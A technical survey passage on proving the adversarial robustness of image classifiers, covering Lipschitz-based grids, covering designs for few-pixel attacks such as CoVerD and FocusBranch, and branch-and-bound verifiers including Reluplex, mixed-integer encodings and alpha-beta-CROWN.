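Huang and colleagues say DLV is guaranteed to find any adversarial example that exists for the given region and manipulations. Goodfellow and Papernot object that the guarantee is not absolute, because DLV assumes that only some of the hidden neurons matter for each image. The search could miss an adversarial example that relies on one of the other neurons.

The theorems do not rule out this objection, because they cover only the region that DLV searches. DLV selects the neurons whose outputs lie furthest from the layer's average, on the reasonable guess that changing them is most likely to change the class, and defines the region as a box in which only those outputs vary. This box may leave out most of the changes that an attacker could make. For a photograph of a street sign, DLV reported that the network was safe when 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264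 outputs could vary, so more than 99% of them stayed fixed.

I think the objection is decisive for DLV in practice. The tool also relaxes refinement, treats groups as independent and cannot confirm that its manipulations are minimal, so a "safe" verdict is closer to a thorough test than to a proof. But an adversarial image it finds is solid evidence, because anyone can run the network on it.

DLV is slow as an attack, though. On CIFAR-10 images, it took 158 seconds on average to find an adversarial example, while a later tool, L0-TRE, took 0.25 seconds, according to *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018).

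### Covering the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

Wu and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind DLV, replace minimality with a condition that mathematics can supply. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let p(x, i) be the network's confidence in class i at image x, a number between 0 and 1. The constant Lᵢ for that class satisfies

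|p(x′, i) − p(x, i)| ≤ Lᵢ × (distance between x and x′)

for all pairs of images. If the network's answer at x is class y, and its confidence in y exceeds its confidence in every other class by at least g, the answer can't change within a distance of

g / (L_y + the largest Lᵢ among the other classes).

One run of the network covers a ball of images, including those between brightness levels. If the lead is 0.6 and both constants are 5, the ball has a radius of 0.06. Checking a finite grid proves a continuous region safe if the answer is the same at every grid point and the balls around the points together cover the region.

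Wu and colleagues use such grids to estimate the maximum safe radius, the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. With a spacing of τ between grid points and n values per image, no image in the region is further from a grid point than τ/2 in L∞, or √n × τ/2 in L2. If every grid point's ball reaches that far, the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid exceeds the true radius by at most the same amount. This condition is hard to meet near a boundary between classes, where the lead shrinks to zero and the balls shrink with it. Apart from borderline cases, it can hold only if no boundary crosses the region, so the grid is better suited to proving a region safe than to measuring the maximum safe radius exactly.

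The main difficulty is the number of grid points. Suppose the lead is at least 0.4 everywhere on the grid and can fall by at most 0.4 for each brightness level of L∞ change. Each point then covers one level on either side, so the points can be 2 levels apart, and a budget of 8 levels needs 9 points per value. The grid has 9 points if one value can change, 729 if three can, about 3.5 billion if ten can, and 9^3072, or about 10^2931, if all 3,072 can. In L2, the spacing also has to shrink as more values can change, because the centre of a cell gets further from its corners. Wu and colleagues prove that the computing time is polynomial in the ratio of the region's radius to the spacing, but exponential in the number of values.

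Their tool, DeepGame, therefore computes upper and lower bounds on the safe radius instead of searching the whole grid. A randomised tree search looks for ever closer adversarial examples, each of which gives an upper bound. A second search works outwards from the original image and raises the lower bound. For one image of a handwritten digit, the bounds after several iterations were 0.012 and 2.84 in L2, a gap of more than a factor of 200. Iterations of the lower-bound search took minutes at first, then hours.

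The lower bound also depends on a valid Lipschitz constant, which Wu and colleagues assume is known. An overestimate only makes the grid finer than necessary, but with an underestimate the search could miss an adversarial example between grid points.

### What has replaced these methods

For L∞ neighbourhoods, verifiers that split the problem on the behaviour of individual ReLUs have replaced both DLV and Lipschitz grids. Current methods for rotations and shifts, which have few parameters, are still based on sampling combined with a Lipschitz constant. But the constant now bounds how fast the pixels change with the angle, and a separate verifier checks the network.

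*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in DeepG, an influential earlier method. DeepG rotates the image by a sample of angles and records each pixel's brightness. For each pixel, it fits one straight line below the recorded values and another above them, as functions of the angle. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far the brightness could go past either line between the sampled angles, and moves the lines apart by that much. The true brightness now lies between the lines at every angle, even with bilinear interpolation, which VeriVis could not handle. A verifier then checks the network on all images whose pixels stay between their lines. Some of these images are not rotations of the original, so the proof can fail even when no harmful rotation exists. Splitting the range of angles into shorter intervals brings the lines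 closer together and makes a proof more likely.

Verifiers this precise used to be slow. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) called the existing ones "exceedingly slow" and unsuitable for training. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaced the single lines with bent ones that follow the pixels more closely, but Cohen and colleagues found that this approach scales poorly to large networks. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel, and runs up to 526 times as fast. *TSS* (2020) also combines sampling with a Lipschitz bound, but it relies on randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

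Proofs are still hard to obtain for some camera movements. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies similar bounds to how a picture changes when the camera moves in three dimensions. It proved a CIFAR-10 network robust in 69% of cases when the camera rolled by up to 5°, which only rotates the picture. This fell to 10% when the camera tilted up or down by up to 5°, and to 7% when it turned sideways. Computing the bounds on the pixels took 1,859 seconds, while verifying the network took 41 seconds.

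## Proving robustness to changes in a few pixels

A rotation or a camera movement has only a few parameters. An attacker who may recolour any t pixels in any way also chooses which pixels, and the number of possible sets grows very quickly with t. A 32-by-32 image has about 178 million sets of three pixels, 46 billion sets of four and 9.3 × 10^12 sets of five. A 28-by-28 image, the size used in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, has 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five. In a colour image, each set of five can take about 10^36 combinations of colours, so enumeration is infeasible, as it already is for two pixels.

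A verifier can check all recolourings of one set of pixels at once. It lets those pixels take any colour, holds the rest of the image fixed and calculates a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is above zero, no recolouring of those pixels changes the answer. The remaining obstacle is the number of sets. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPUPoly, a fast verifier, took about 16 milliseconds per set on a small network for MNIST digits. At that speed, one graphics processor would need about eight years to check every set of four pixels in a single image.

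### Covering designs

One proof can settle many sets at once. Suppose an image has seven pixels, numbered 1 to 7, and the attacker may change two of them. There are 21 pairs, but each of them lies inside one of these seven blocks:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

If a verifier proves that the classifier's answer stays the same whatever colours pixels 1, 2 and 3 take, the proof also covers every change to pixels 1 and 2 alone, because pixel 3 may keep its original colour. The same holds for the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}. Seven successful proofs about triples can therefore cover 21 pairs, provided no two triples share a pair.

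If the proof fails for a block of three pixels, the classifier may still be robust to changes in any two of them. There may be an adversarial example that changes all three pixels, which the attacker is not allowed to do, or the verifier's bound may be too loose. The verifier then has to try the three pairs separately.

The seven blocks form a covering design, a collection of blocks of k pixels in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each attempt is more likely to fail. In the MNIST example, GPUPoly succeeded on 94% of randomly chosen blocks of 34 pixels and 66% of blocks of 41.

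### Calzone and CoVerD

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, was the first tool to build on this idea. It tests 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, recording how often GPUPoly succeeds and how long it takes. It uses these figures to calculate which block size to start with and which smaller sizes to use when a proof fails. If a block has shrunk to t pixels and GPUPoly still cannot prove it safe, Calzone passes it to a slower, exact solver. The method is sound, meaning it never declares a neighbourhood safe when it contains an adversarial example. It is also complete, so given unlimited time it always either proves safety or finds an adversarial example.

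Calzone often ran out of time at five pixels, even with a limit of five hours per image, partly because of the size of its coverings. Nobody knows the smallest possible covering for most combinations of image size, block size and t, but the Schönheim bound gives a general lower limit. For 28-by-28 images, Calzone's coverings were on average about four times this bound at t = 4 and more than eight times at t = 5.

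Shapira and colleagues' tool, CoVerD, gets smaller coverings from projective geometry. The seven blocks above are the simplest case, the lines of a geometry with seven points. Such geometries give coverings with very few blocks, but they exist only for certain numbers of points, which do not include 784 or 1,024. CoVerD therefore takes a geometry with more points than the image has pixels, picks a random point for each pixel and deletes all the other points from the blocks. If we keep only pixels 1 to 4 from the seven-point example, the blocks that still contain a pair are {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}. They cover all six remaining pairs, because two pixels that shared a block still share it after other points are deleted.

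The blocks now differ in size, but a formula gives their average size and variance whichever points CoVerD picks. CoVerD can therefore compare coverings without building them, as some would take more than 100 gigabytes of memory. For the MNIST image at t = 4, one candidate had 292,561 blocks with an average of 34 pixels, and another had 137,561 blocks with an average of 41. CoVerD chose the first because it predicted that fewer of its blocks would need splitting, so the proof would take 21 minutes instead of 28. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It needed 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, about one for every 24,000 four-pixel sets, and never used the exact solver. On average, CoVerD verified robust images 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast at t = 5.

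Both tools do unnecessary work because they require a block of 34 pixels to be safe even if all 34 change, although the attacker can change only four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, avoid this by counting only the t pixels that can do the most damage, where t is the number the attacker can change. GPUPoly computes its limit on the margin from a weighted sum of pixel values, and each pixel can lower that sum by at most a certain amount. Suppose the sum starts at 1.0 and the five pixels in a block can lower it by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If all five may change, the sum can fall to −0.3 and the proof fails. If only two may change, the worst case is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the proof succeeds. This change made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

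This calculation also works with the whole image as a single block, which would make coverings unnecessary, but the result is usually too loose to prove robustness. On a small CIFAR-10 network, an exact check with Calzone showed that 61 of 70 correctly classified images were robust to any change of one pixel, while the whole-image calculation proved none of those 61 robust.

### FocusBranch

Computing a single bound over the whole image takes little compute but gives a loose result, while a covering gives tighter bounds but requires a great many of them. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a verifier that can also work between these extremes.

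FocusBranch divides the problem into nodes, each with a set of focus pixels and a level l between 0 and t. A node covers all changes in which at most t − l of the altered pixels lie outside its focus set. For example, if up to t = 4 pixels of an eight-pixel image may change, a node with focus pixels {1,3,7,8} at level 2 allows at most two altered pixels outside the set. It covers a change to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, but not one to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 are all outside the set.

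At level 0 there is no restriction, so the node covers every change the attacker can make. At level t every altered pixel must be in the focus set, so the node is the same as one of CoVerD's blocks with the improved bound. To bound a node, FocusBranch adds up the l largest amounts from the focus set and then the t − l largest from all the remaining pixels. If the four most damaging pixels in the example are 2, 4, 5 and 6, a whole-image bound counts all four, but the node's bound counts only two.

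When the bound fails to prove a node safe, FocusBranch splits the node in one of two ways:

- If there are more focus pixels than the level, it uses a covering design to replace the focus set with smaller ones and keeps the level the same. The node {1,3,7,8} at level 2 becomes {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which between them contain every pair from the original four. Deng and colleagues call this super branching.
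- If the number of focus pixels equals the level, it adds one more pixel and raises the level by one. The node {1,3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each of the other six pixels. This is concrete branching.

Either way, the new nodes together cover exactly the same changes as the old node, so if they are all safe, the old node is too.

Starting at a low level can save a lot of work. For a 28-by-28 image and t = 5, level 1 has only 784 nodes, each with one focus pixel. Proving one of them safe proves the same for all 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that contain that pixel. But a low-level node leaves the attacker more freedom, so its bound is more likely to fail. FocusBranch therefore samples nodes at every level to estimate how many it could prove safe and how long each bound would take, then starts at the level with the lowest predicted total time.

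Concrete branching ends at level t, where the node specifies every pixel that may change. If the bound still fails there, FocusBranch gives the node to Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. FocusBranch is thus sound and complete as long as the solver is. In 92.6% of its successful proofs, FocusBranch never used the solver. When Deng and colleagues gave Gurobi the whole problem, it verified no image on any convolutional network.

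### Results on thirteen networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected and seven convolutional networks. They used 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing pictures) and 10 from CIFAR-10, but tested the largest MNIST network on only 10 images. A candidate is a network paired with an image that it classifies correctly and for which nobody has found an adversarial example within the budget. FocusBranch ran on four graphics processors and had 30 minutes for each candidate, or an hour on the largest network. The table gives the results for five pixels, where the best earlier tool is CoVerD with the improved bound.

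| Networks | Images tested | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by best earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 fully connected | 600 | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) |
| 5 convolutional | 500 | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) |

Successful proofs took 75 seconds on average for the fully connected networks and 151 seconds for the convolutional ones. The percentages are shares of the candidates, so they are higher than verified accuracy. FocusBranch verified 61.2% of all the images tested for the fully connected networks and 54.8% for the convolutional ones, compared with attacked accuracies of 70.2% and 63.8%. The success rate falls from 98.8% of candidates with a budget of four pixels to 57% with a budget of six.

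The improvement comes from the new nodes only on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch almost always starts at level t, where it does essentially the same thing as the earlier tool. A convolutional filter covers only a small patch of the image, so many of the weighted sums depend on just a few pixels. If even one or two pixels anywhere in the image can change, they can include the most damaging of those few, which makes the bound loose.

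A test with parallel computing switched off separates the two effects. It covered five and six pixels, plus three pixels for the largest MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network. FocusBranch verified 292 candidates on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the earlier tool, but only 140 on convolutional networks, compared with 155. Its advantage on convolutional networks in the main experiment therefore comes mostly from bounding many nodes at once on a graphics processor. This engineering gain is useful to anyone who wants a proof, but the older method could probably share it.

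The comparison leaves out auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, because it reported some images as verified even though adversarial examples for them were already known. Deng and colleagues traced this to the code, not the underlying mathematics. The library's routine for few-pixel changes assumes every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of the networks rescale their inputs to a different range.

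### What the tools can prove on CIFAR-10

Deng and colleagues tested only one CIFAR-10 network, a convolutional network with 4,852 neurons, and allowed changes to three pixels rather than five. The network classified nine of the ten images correctly, and four of those nine had known adversarial examples. FocusBranch verified four of the remaining five images and reached the 30-minute limit on the fifth. Three of the proofs took between 132 and 142 seconds and the fourth took 801 seconds, for an average of 302. With parallel computing switched off, FocusBranch verified none of the five.

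The earlier tool verified three of the five images within 30 minutes, but on different hardware, so the times are not comparable. Ten images are also too few to estimate accuracy reliably, and these ten seem easier than most, since the same network classified only 70 of the first 100 test images correctly.

Colour makes the problem much harder, since three colour pixels contain nine values that can change. To prove a CIFAR-10 image robust to three-pixel changes, CoVerD needed an average of 5.8 million calls to GPUPoly and 1,934 calls to the exact solver. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, it needed about 9,900 calls to GPUPoly and almost none to the solver. A CIFAR-10 image has only about twice as many three-pixel sets as an MNIST image, so most of the difference comes from looser bounds, which make CoVerD use much smaller blocks.

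The largest network in the study, an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, was also limited to three pixels. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates in an average of 793 seconds. Someone with a small CIFAR-10 network and several powerful graphics processors can therefore realistically prove robustness to three-pixel changes for a few images. There is no comparable evidence for five pixels or for the much larger networks that lead the robustness rankings.

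### How attackers search

Even for CoVerD, finding one harmful change takes much less computation than proving that there is none. On CIFAR-10 images that were not robust to three-pixel changes, it made about 92,000 calls to GPUPoly on average, roughly a sixtieth of the number it needed to prove an image robust. Specialised attacks are better at finding such images, and Deng and colleagues ran one on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images before trying to verify them.

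The one-pixel attack by Su and colleagues uses differential evolution and describes each candidate change with five numbers: the pixel's row and column and its new red, green and blue values. It starts with 400 random candidates. To make a new one, it takes an existing candidate and adds half the difference between two others. The attack needs only the network's outputs, and it extends easily to more pixels, since a five-pixel change is a list of 25 numbers. It avoids searching all of the trillions of possible pixel sets, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists.

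*GreedyPixel* (2025) avoids a joint search by changing one pixel at a time. It ranks the pixels using gradients from a substitute network, then tries changes to each in that order on the target network and keeps those that help. The attack is not restricted to a few pixels, but a five-pixel example shows how many fewer trials a one-at-a-time search needs. If each pixel had eight candidate colours, a joint search over five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would try about 3 × 10^17 combinations, while choosing the best single change five times in a row would take about 41,000 trials.

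The price is that a greedy search can miss pixels that are harmful only in combination. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, measure how far two pixels have been brightened, and suppose the margin is

m(a, b) = 1 − 2 max(0, a + b − 1).

Brightening either pixel alone leaves the margin at 1, so a greedy search gains nothing by changing either one. Brightening both fully lowers the margin to −1. Differential evolution can change both pixels in one step, so it may or may not find this example. A complete verifier with a budget of two pixels would find it given enough time, because at least one block in its covering contains both pixels.

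## Covering a continuous neighbourhood by branch and bound

Under an L∞ budget, all 3,072 values of an image can change at once, so neither a list of images nor a covering by small sets of pixels helps. A proof is still possible because each ReLU in the network is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero, which gives finitely many on/off patterns. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and its minimum is easy to find. A verifier can therefore search over patterns instead of images. It does this by branch and bound, splitting the problem into cases, computing a lower bound on the margin in each, and splitting again only where that bound is not above zero.

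### On/off patterns

Suppose that a network's input is a single number x, which an attacker can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and that its margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The first ReLU switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = 0.5. Below 0 both are off and the margin is 0.2. Between 0 and 0.5 only the first is on and the margin is 0.2 + x. Above 0.5 both are on and the margin is 0.7. The smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is robust. Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, but the pattern with the first off and the second on is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5.

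Within any one pattern, each "on" or "off" is a linear condition on the pixels. Finding the smallest margin there is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. The difficulty is that n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n patterns. A ReLU is undecided if the verifier cannot rule out that it is on for some images in the neighbourhood and off for others.

Computing interval bounds is the fastest way to find out which ReLUs are undecided. The verifier works through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. For the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lower limit of inputs with positive weights and the upper limit of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU is on throughout the neighbourhood if its input is always positive, and off if its input is always negative. In the example, the two ReLUs' inputs range from −1 to 1 and from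 −1.5 to 0.5, so both ReLUs are undecided.

The same arithmetic gives a lower limit on the margin. The first ReLU outputs at least 0 and the second at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.2 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.3. Because this limit is negative, it doesn't establish whether the network is robust. The limit is loose because the first ReLU outputs 0 only when x is 0 or less, while the second outputs 0.5 only when x is 1. Interval bounds ignore that both outputs depend on the same x. But they take so little computation that they can also serve as a training loss.

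### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, to handle ReLUs. It searches for an input that violates the property, which in the example means an x with a margin of zero or less. It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. It might start with x = 0, a first output of 0 and a second output of 0.2. The margin is then zero, but the second ReLU's input is −0.5, so its output should be 0. Reluplex repairs such a mismatch by changing one of the two variables, which may break another constraint that it then has to repair. It splits a ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times.

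During the search, Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable. In the example, this kind of reasoning proves that no adversarial example exists, without any split. A margin of zero or less would require the second output to exceed the first by at least 0.2. The second output is at most 0.5, so the first output and x are both at most 0.3. The second ReLU's input is then at most −0.2, so that ReLU is off and the margin is at least 0.2, which contradicts the assumption that it is zero or less.

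Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 patterns (about 2 × 10^90). Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs before tighter limits settled the rest. Of the properties proved for most of the networks, the hardest took about 1.5 million splits and 110 hours in total across 41 networks, or about 37,000 splits per network. The method still takes exponential time in the worst case, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

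Reluplex answered each of eight simpler questions about two of these networks in at most 93 seconds. Gurobi, the commercial solver that FocusBranch uses as a last resort, answered three of them within a second without having to split cases. It timed out after four hours on the other five, which did require splitting.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Much of Gurobi's trouble probably came from how the problem was written, because a better formulation later made it faster than Reluplex. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, described the whole network with linear constraints in which some variables have to be whole numbers. For an undecided ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, they add a switch a, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. The output y then has to satisfy

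y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), a ∈ {0, 1}.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. So the constraints allow only y = max(0, z). A ReLU that is certainly on or certainly off needs no switch.

The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which relaxes the problem to a linear program. In the example, the relaxed minimum is −0.05 at x = 0, with the second switch at 0.5 and the second output at 0.25, although the real ReLU would output 0 there. Since the minimum is not above zero, the solver sets a switch to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves both.

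The limits l and u appear in the constraints, so tighter limits bring the relaxed minimum closer to the true one. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval bounds and run a slower linear program only for neurons whose sign is still uncertain. They also drop any class that is certain to score lower than another. In one experiment, computing the limits over all possible images instead of just the neighbourhood raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

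With this encoding, Tjeng and colleagues were the first to calculate the exact robust accuracy of an MNIST classifier at an L∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. The network misclassified the original or had an adversarial example for 4.38% of the 10,000 test images, and the verifier proved the rest robust, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack that returns to the neighbourhood after each step, had found failures on 4.11% of the images, missing 27 vulnerable ones. The best earlier proofs had shown only that the network failed on at most 5.82%.

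The convolutional network had 4,804 ReLUs, of which an average of 121 were undecided. That allows up to 2^121 patterns, or about 3 × 10^36, but more than 95% of the images needed no branching. The largest search solved 1,387 linear programs. The whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

This speed depended heavily on training the network to be easy to verify. A network with the same architecture but ordinary adversarial training had 546 undecided ReLUs per image and took an average of 136 seconds, compared with 3.5. Some checks reached the 20-minute limit, so Tjeng and colleagues could say only that this network failed on between 4.21% and 7.21% of all the images. For a small CIFAR-10 network trained for verification, they narrowed the failure rate at 2/255 to between 49.84% and 50.20%, although the network already misclassified 39.14% of the unaltered images.

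### Bound propagation with adjustable slopes

Linear programs require a lot of computation on large networks and are hard to run on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN mostly avoids them. This verifier, which won the latest competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), uses bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron layer by layer. In the simplest form, interval bounds, the limits are fixed numbers. α,β-CROWN uses linear functions instead, which preserve information about how neurons depend on shared inputs.

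Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the method behind the name. For each undecided ReLU, the verifier uses one straight line above the function and one below it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range. The lower line passes through zero with any slope α from 0 to 1. To get a lower bound on the margin, the verifier uses the lower line for each ReLU that raises the margin and the upper line for each one that reduces it.

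In the example, the first ReLU becomes αx. The second has an input between −1.5 and 0.5, so it becomes 0.25(x + 1). Substituting both gives

m(x) ≥ 0.2 + αx − 0.25(x + 1) = −0.05 + (α − 0.25)x.

The smallest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −0.05 − |α − 0.25|. A slope of 0 gives −0.3, no better than interval bounds, and a slope of 1 gives −0.8. The best slope, 0.25, gives −0.05, the same as the relaxed mixed-integer program. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes always match the relaxed program, provided both methods use the same limits on the hidden neurons. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any time, and its proofs will still be sound.

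In a deep network, the verifier makes the substitution layer by layer, starting from the output. The margin against a given wrong class is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replacing those ReLUs with lines turns it into a weighted sum of their inputs, which are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The verifier repeats this until it has a linear function of the pixels over a box. The signs of the weights then determine the minimum, as for a linear classifier. The limits l and u on hidden neurons come from the same procedure, with each neuron treated as the output. α,β-CROWN can adjust the slopes in those calculations too, which sometimes gives a better bound than a linear program with fixed limits.

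### Splitting a ReLU

The best line still gives −0.05, so the verifier has to branch. Splitting the first ReLU at x = 0 produces two cases:

- If the first ReLU is off, x is between −1 and 0. The second ReLU's input is then at most −0.5, so it is off as well, and the margin is exactly 0.2.
- If the first ReLU is on, x is between 0 and 1 and the ReLU outputs x. The second ReLU's input now ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5x. The margin is at least 0.2 + x − 0.5x = 0.2 + 0.5x, which is at least 0.2.

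The two cases cover the whole interval, so the network is robust. The second ReLU is still undecided in the second case, but the verifier doesn't need to split it. This is how branch and bound avoids visiting every pattern. With n undecided ReLUs, one successful proof after k splits can rule out as many as 2^(n−k) patterns. The verifier must recompute the second ReLU's range after the split, because with the old upper line, 0.25(x + 1), both cases would still give only −0.05.

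Splitting is harder in a real network, where a hidden ReLU's input depends on many pixels. The condition that this input is positive cuts the box at an angle, and the simple calculation from the signs of the weights works only for a whole box. Ignoring the cut would still give a valid lower bound, but a looser one. In the second case above, for example, minimising 0.2 + 0.5x over the full range from −1 to 1 would give −0.3.

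Wang and colleagues solve this with a second adjustable number, β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. In the second case x is never negative, so subtracting βx can only lower the expression, and the result is still a valid lower limit:

m(x) ≥ 0.2 + 0.5x − βx.

With β = 0.5 the terms in x cancel, and the limit is 0.2 even over the whole box. The verifier chooses β by gradient steps, just like α. The same method also detects impossible patterns. If the first ReLU were off and the second on, the margin would be 0.7 − x. Adding (β + 1)x for the condition x ≤ 0 and subtracting β(x − 0.5) for the condition x ≥ 0.5 gives a limit of 0.7 + 0.5β. This grows without bound as β increases, so the verifier can discard the case.

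Wang and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete. Once it has split every undecided ReLU, the bound in each remaining case is exact, and a negative bound yields an adversarial example. If it stops early, the bounds found so far are still valid.

A graphics processor can bound many cases at once. On one CIFAR-10 network, the method examined an average of 208,000 branches in 118 seconds per problem, where a problem is one image, one budget and one wrong class. It failed to finish 3% of the problems within an hour. An older verifier based on linear programs averaged about 1,000 branches in 2,368 seconds and failed to finish 36%. The older figures come from different hardware, but much of the advantage comes from being able to use a graphics processor.

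Branching also proves more images robust than a single round of bound propagation. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, one round with fixed slopes proved 35.5% of 200 test images robust. The full method proved 44.0%, taking about 6 seconds per image. An attack showed that at most 50.0% could be robust.

A verifier could split the pixel ranges instead, but halving all 3,072 of them once would create 2^3072 boxes. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore splits hidden neurons. Splitting inputs is practical when a network has only a few, as the aircraft networks do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that can split inputs on small problems and splits ReLUs on larger networks.

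### Choosing which ReLU to split

In the example, the second ReLU is the better one to split. If it is off, the margin is 0.2 + ReLU(x), which is at least 0.2. If it is on, the margin is 0.7 + ReLU(x) − x, which is at least 0.7. Both proofs work without recomputing the first ReLU's range, because the loose upper line on the second ReLU had kept the limit below zero.

A real network may offer hundreds of candidates for splitting, and a poor early choice means doing much the same work in both branches. One common rule, BaBSR, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the limit on the margin and chooses the split with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes BaBSR's best few candidates, computes the limits each split would give, and chooses the split with the largest improvement. On the CIFAR-10 network above, switching from BaBSR to FSB reduced the average number of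 branches from 510,000 to 208,000 and the time from 226 to 118 seconds. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN uses a version of FSB with a short list of candidates by default.

FSB looks only one split ahead. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, look two splits ahead near the top of the search, where a bad choice costs most. In Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, they score a split by how many other ReLUs it settles, a in one branch and b in the other:

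ab / (a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine ReLUs in one branch and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that settles five in each scores 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits a higher score because the verifier has to finish both branches. By looking ahead, the two verifiers that Davis and colleagues tested solved up to 57% more problems.

A trial split can also show that another ReLU never needs splitting. If that ReLU is on in both trial branches, it is on throughout the neighbourhood. Davis and colleagues used this check only in Marabou. In α,β-CROWN, the slopes depend on the neurons' limits, so tightening one limit can loosen others.

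### Cutting planes

Adding a cutting plane can also tighten a loose limit. A cutting plane is a linear constraint that every real solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxed problem violate. In the example, x − 0.5 is less than x, so the second ReLU's output cannot exceed the first's. Adding this constraint gives a margin of at least 0.2 without any split. It excludes the false solution at x = 0, where the outputs were 0 and 0.25. Lines drawn around each ReLU separately cannot exclude that solution, because the constraint connects two neurons.

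*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that mixed-integer solvers could quickly solve some problems on which the best specialised verifiers ran out of time. It attributes this to cutting planes, which those verifiers could not use in general form. The paper's method, GCP-CROWN, adds an adjustable multiplier for each cutting plane, much like β for a split. A mixed-integer solver with its branching switched off searches for cutting planes on the CPU, while the GPU does the branching. On one hard set of problems, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many as the best tool from the 2021 competition.

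On a large network, the solver may find no cutting planes before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) therefore derives them from branches that the verifier has already proved safe. Suppose the branch with ReLUs 1 and 3 both off is safe. Any adversarial example must then have at least one of them on, so a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, where each a is 1 if its ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. This constraint holds in the rest of the search, even in branches that have split neither ReLU.

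Zhou and colleagues also try to shorten the list of conditions. If the proof works with only ReLU 3 off, every adversarial example must have ReLU 3 on, which excludes more cases. They build several shallow search trees before the main search to collect such constraints. Their method, BICCOS, works on large networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver were impractical.

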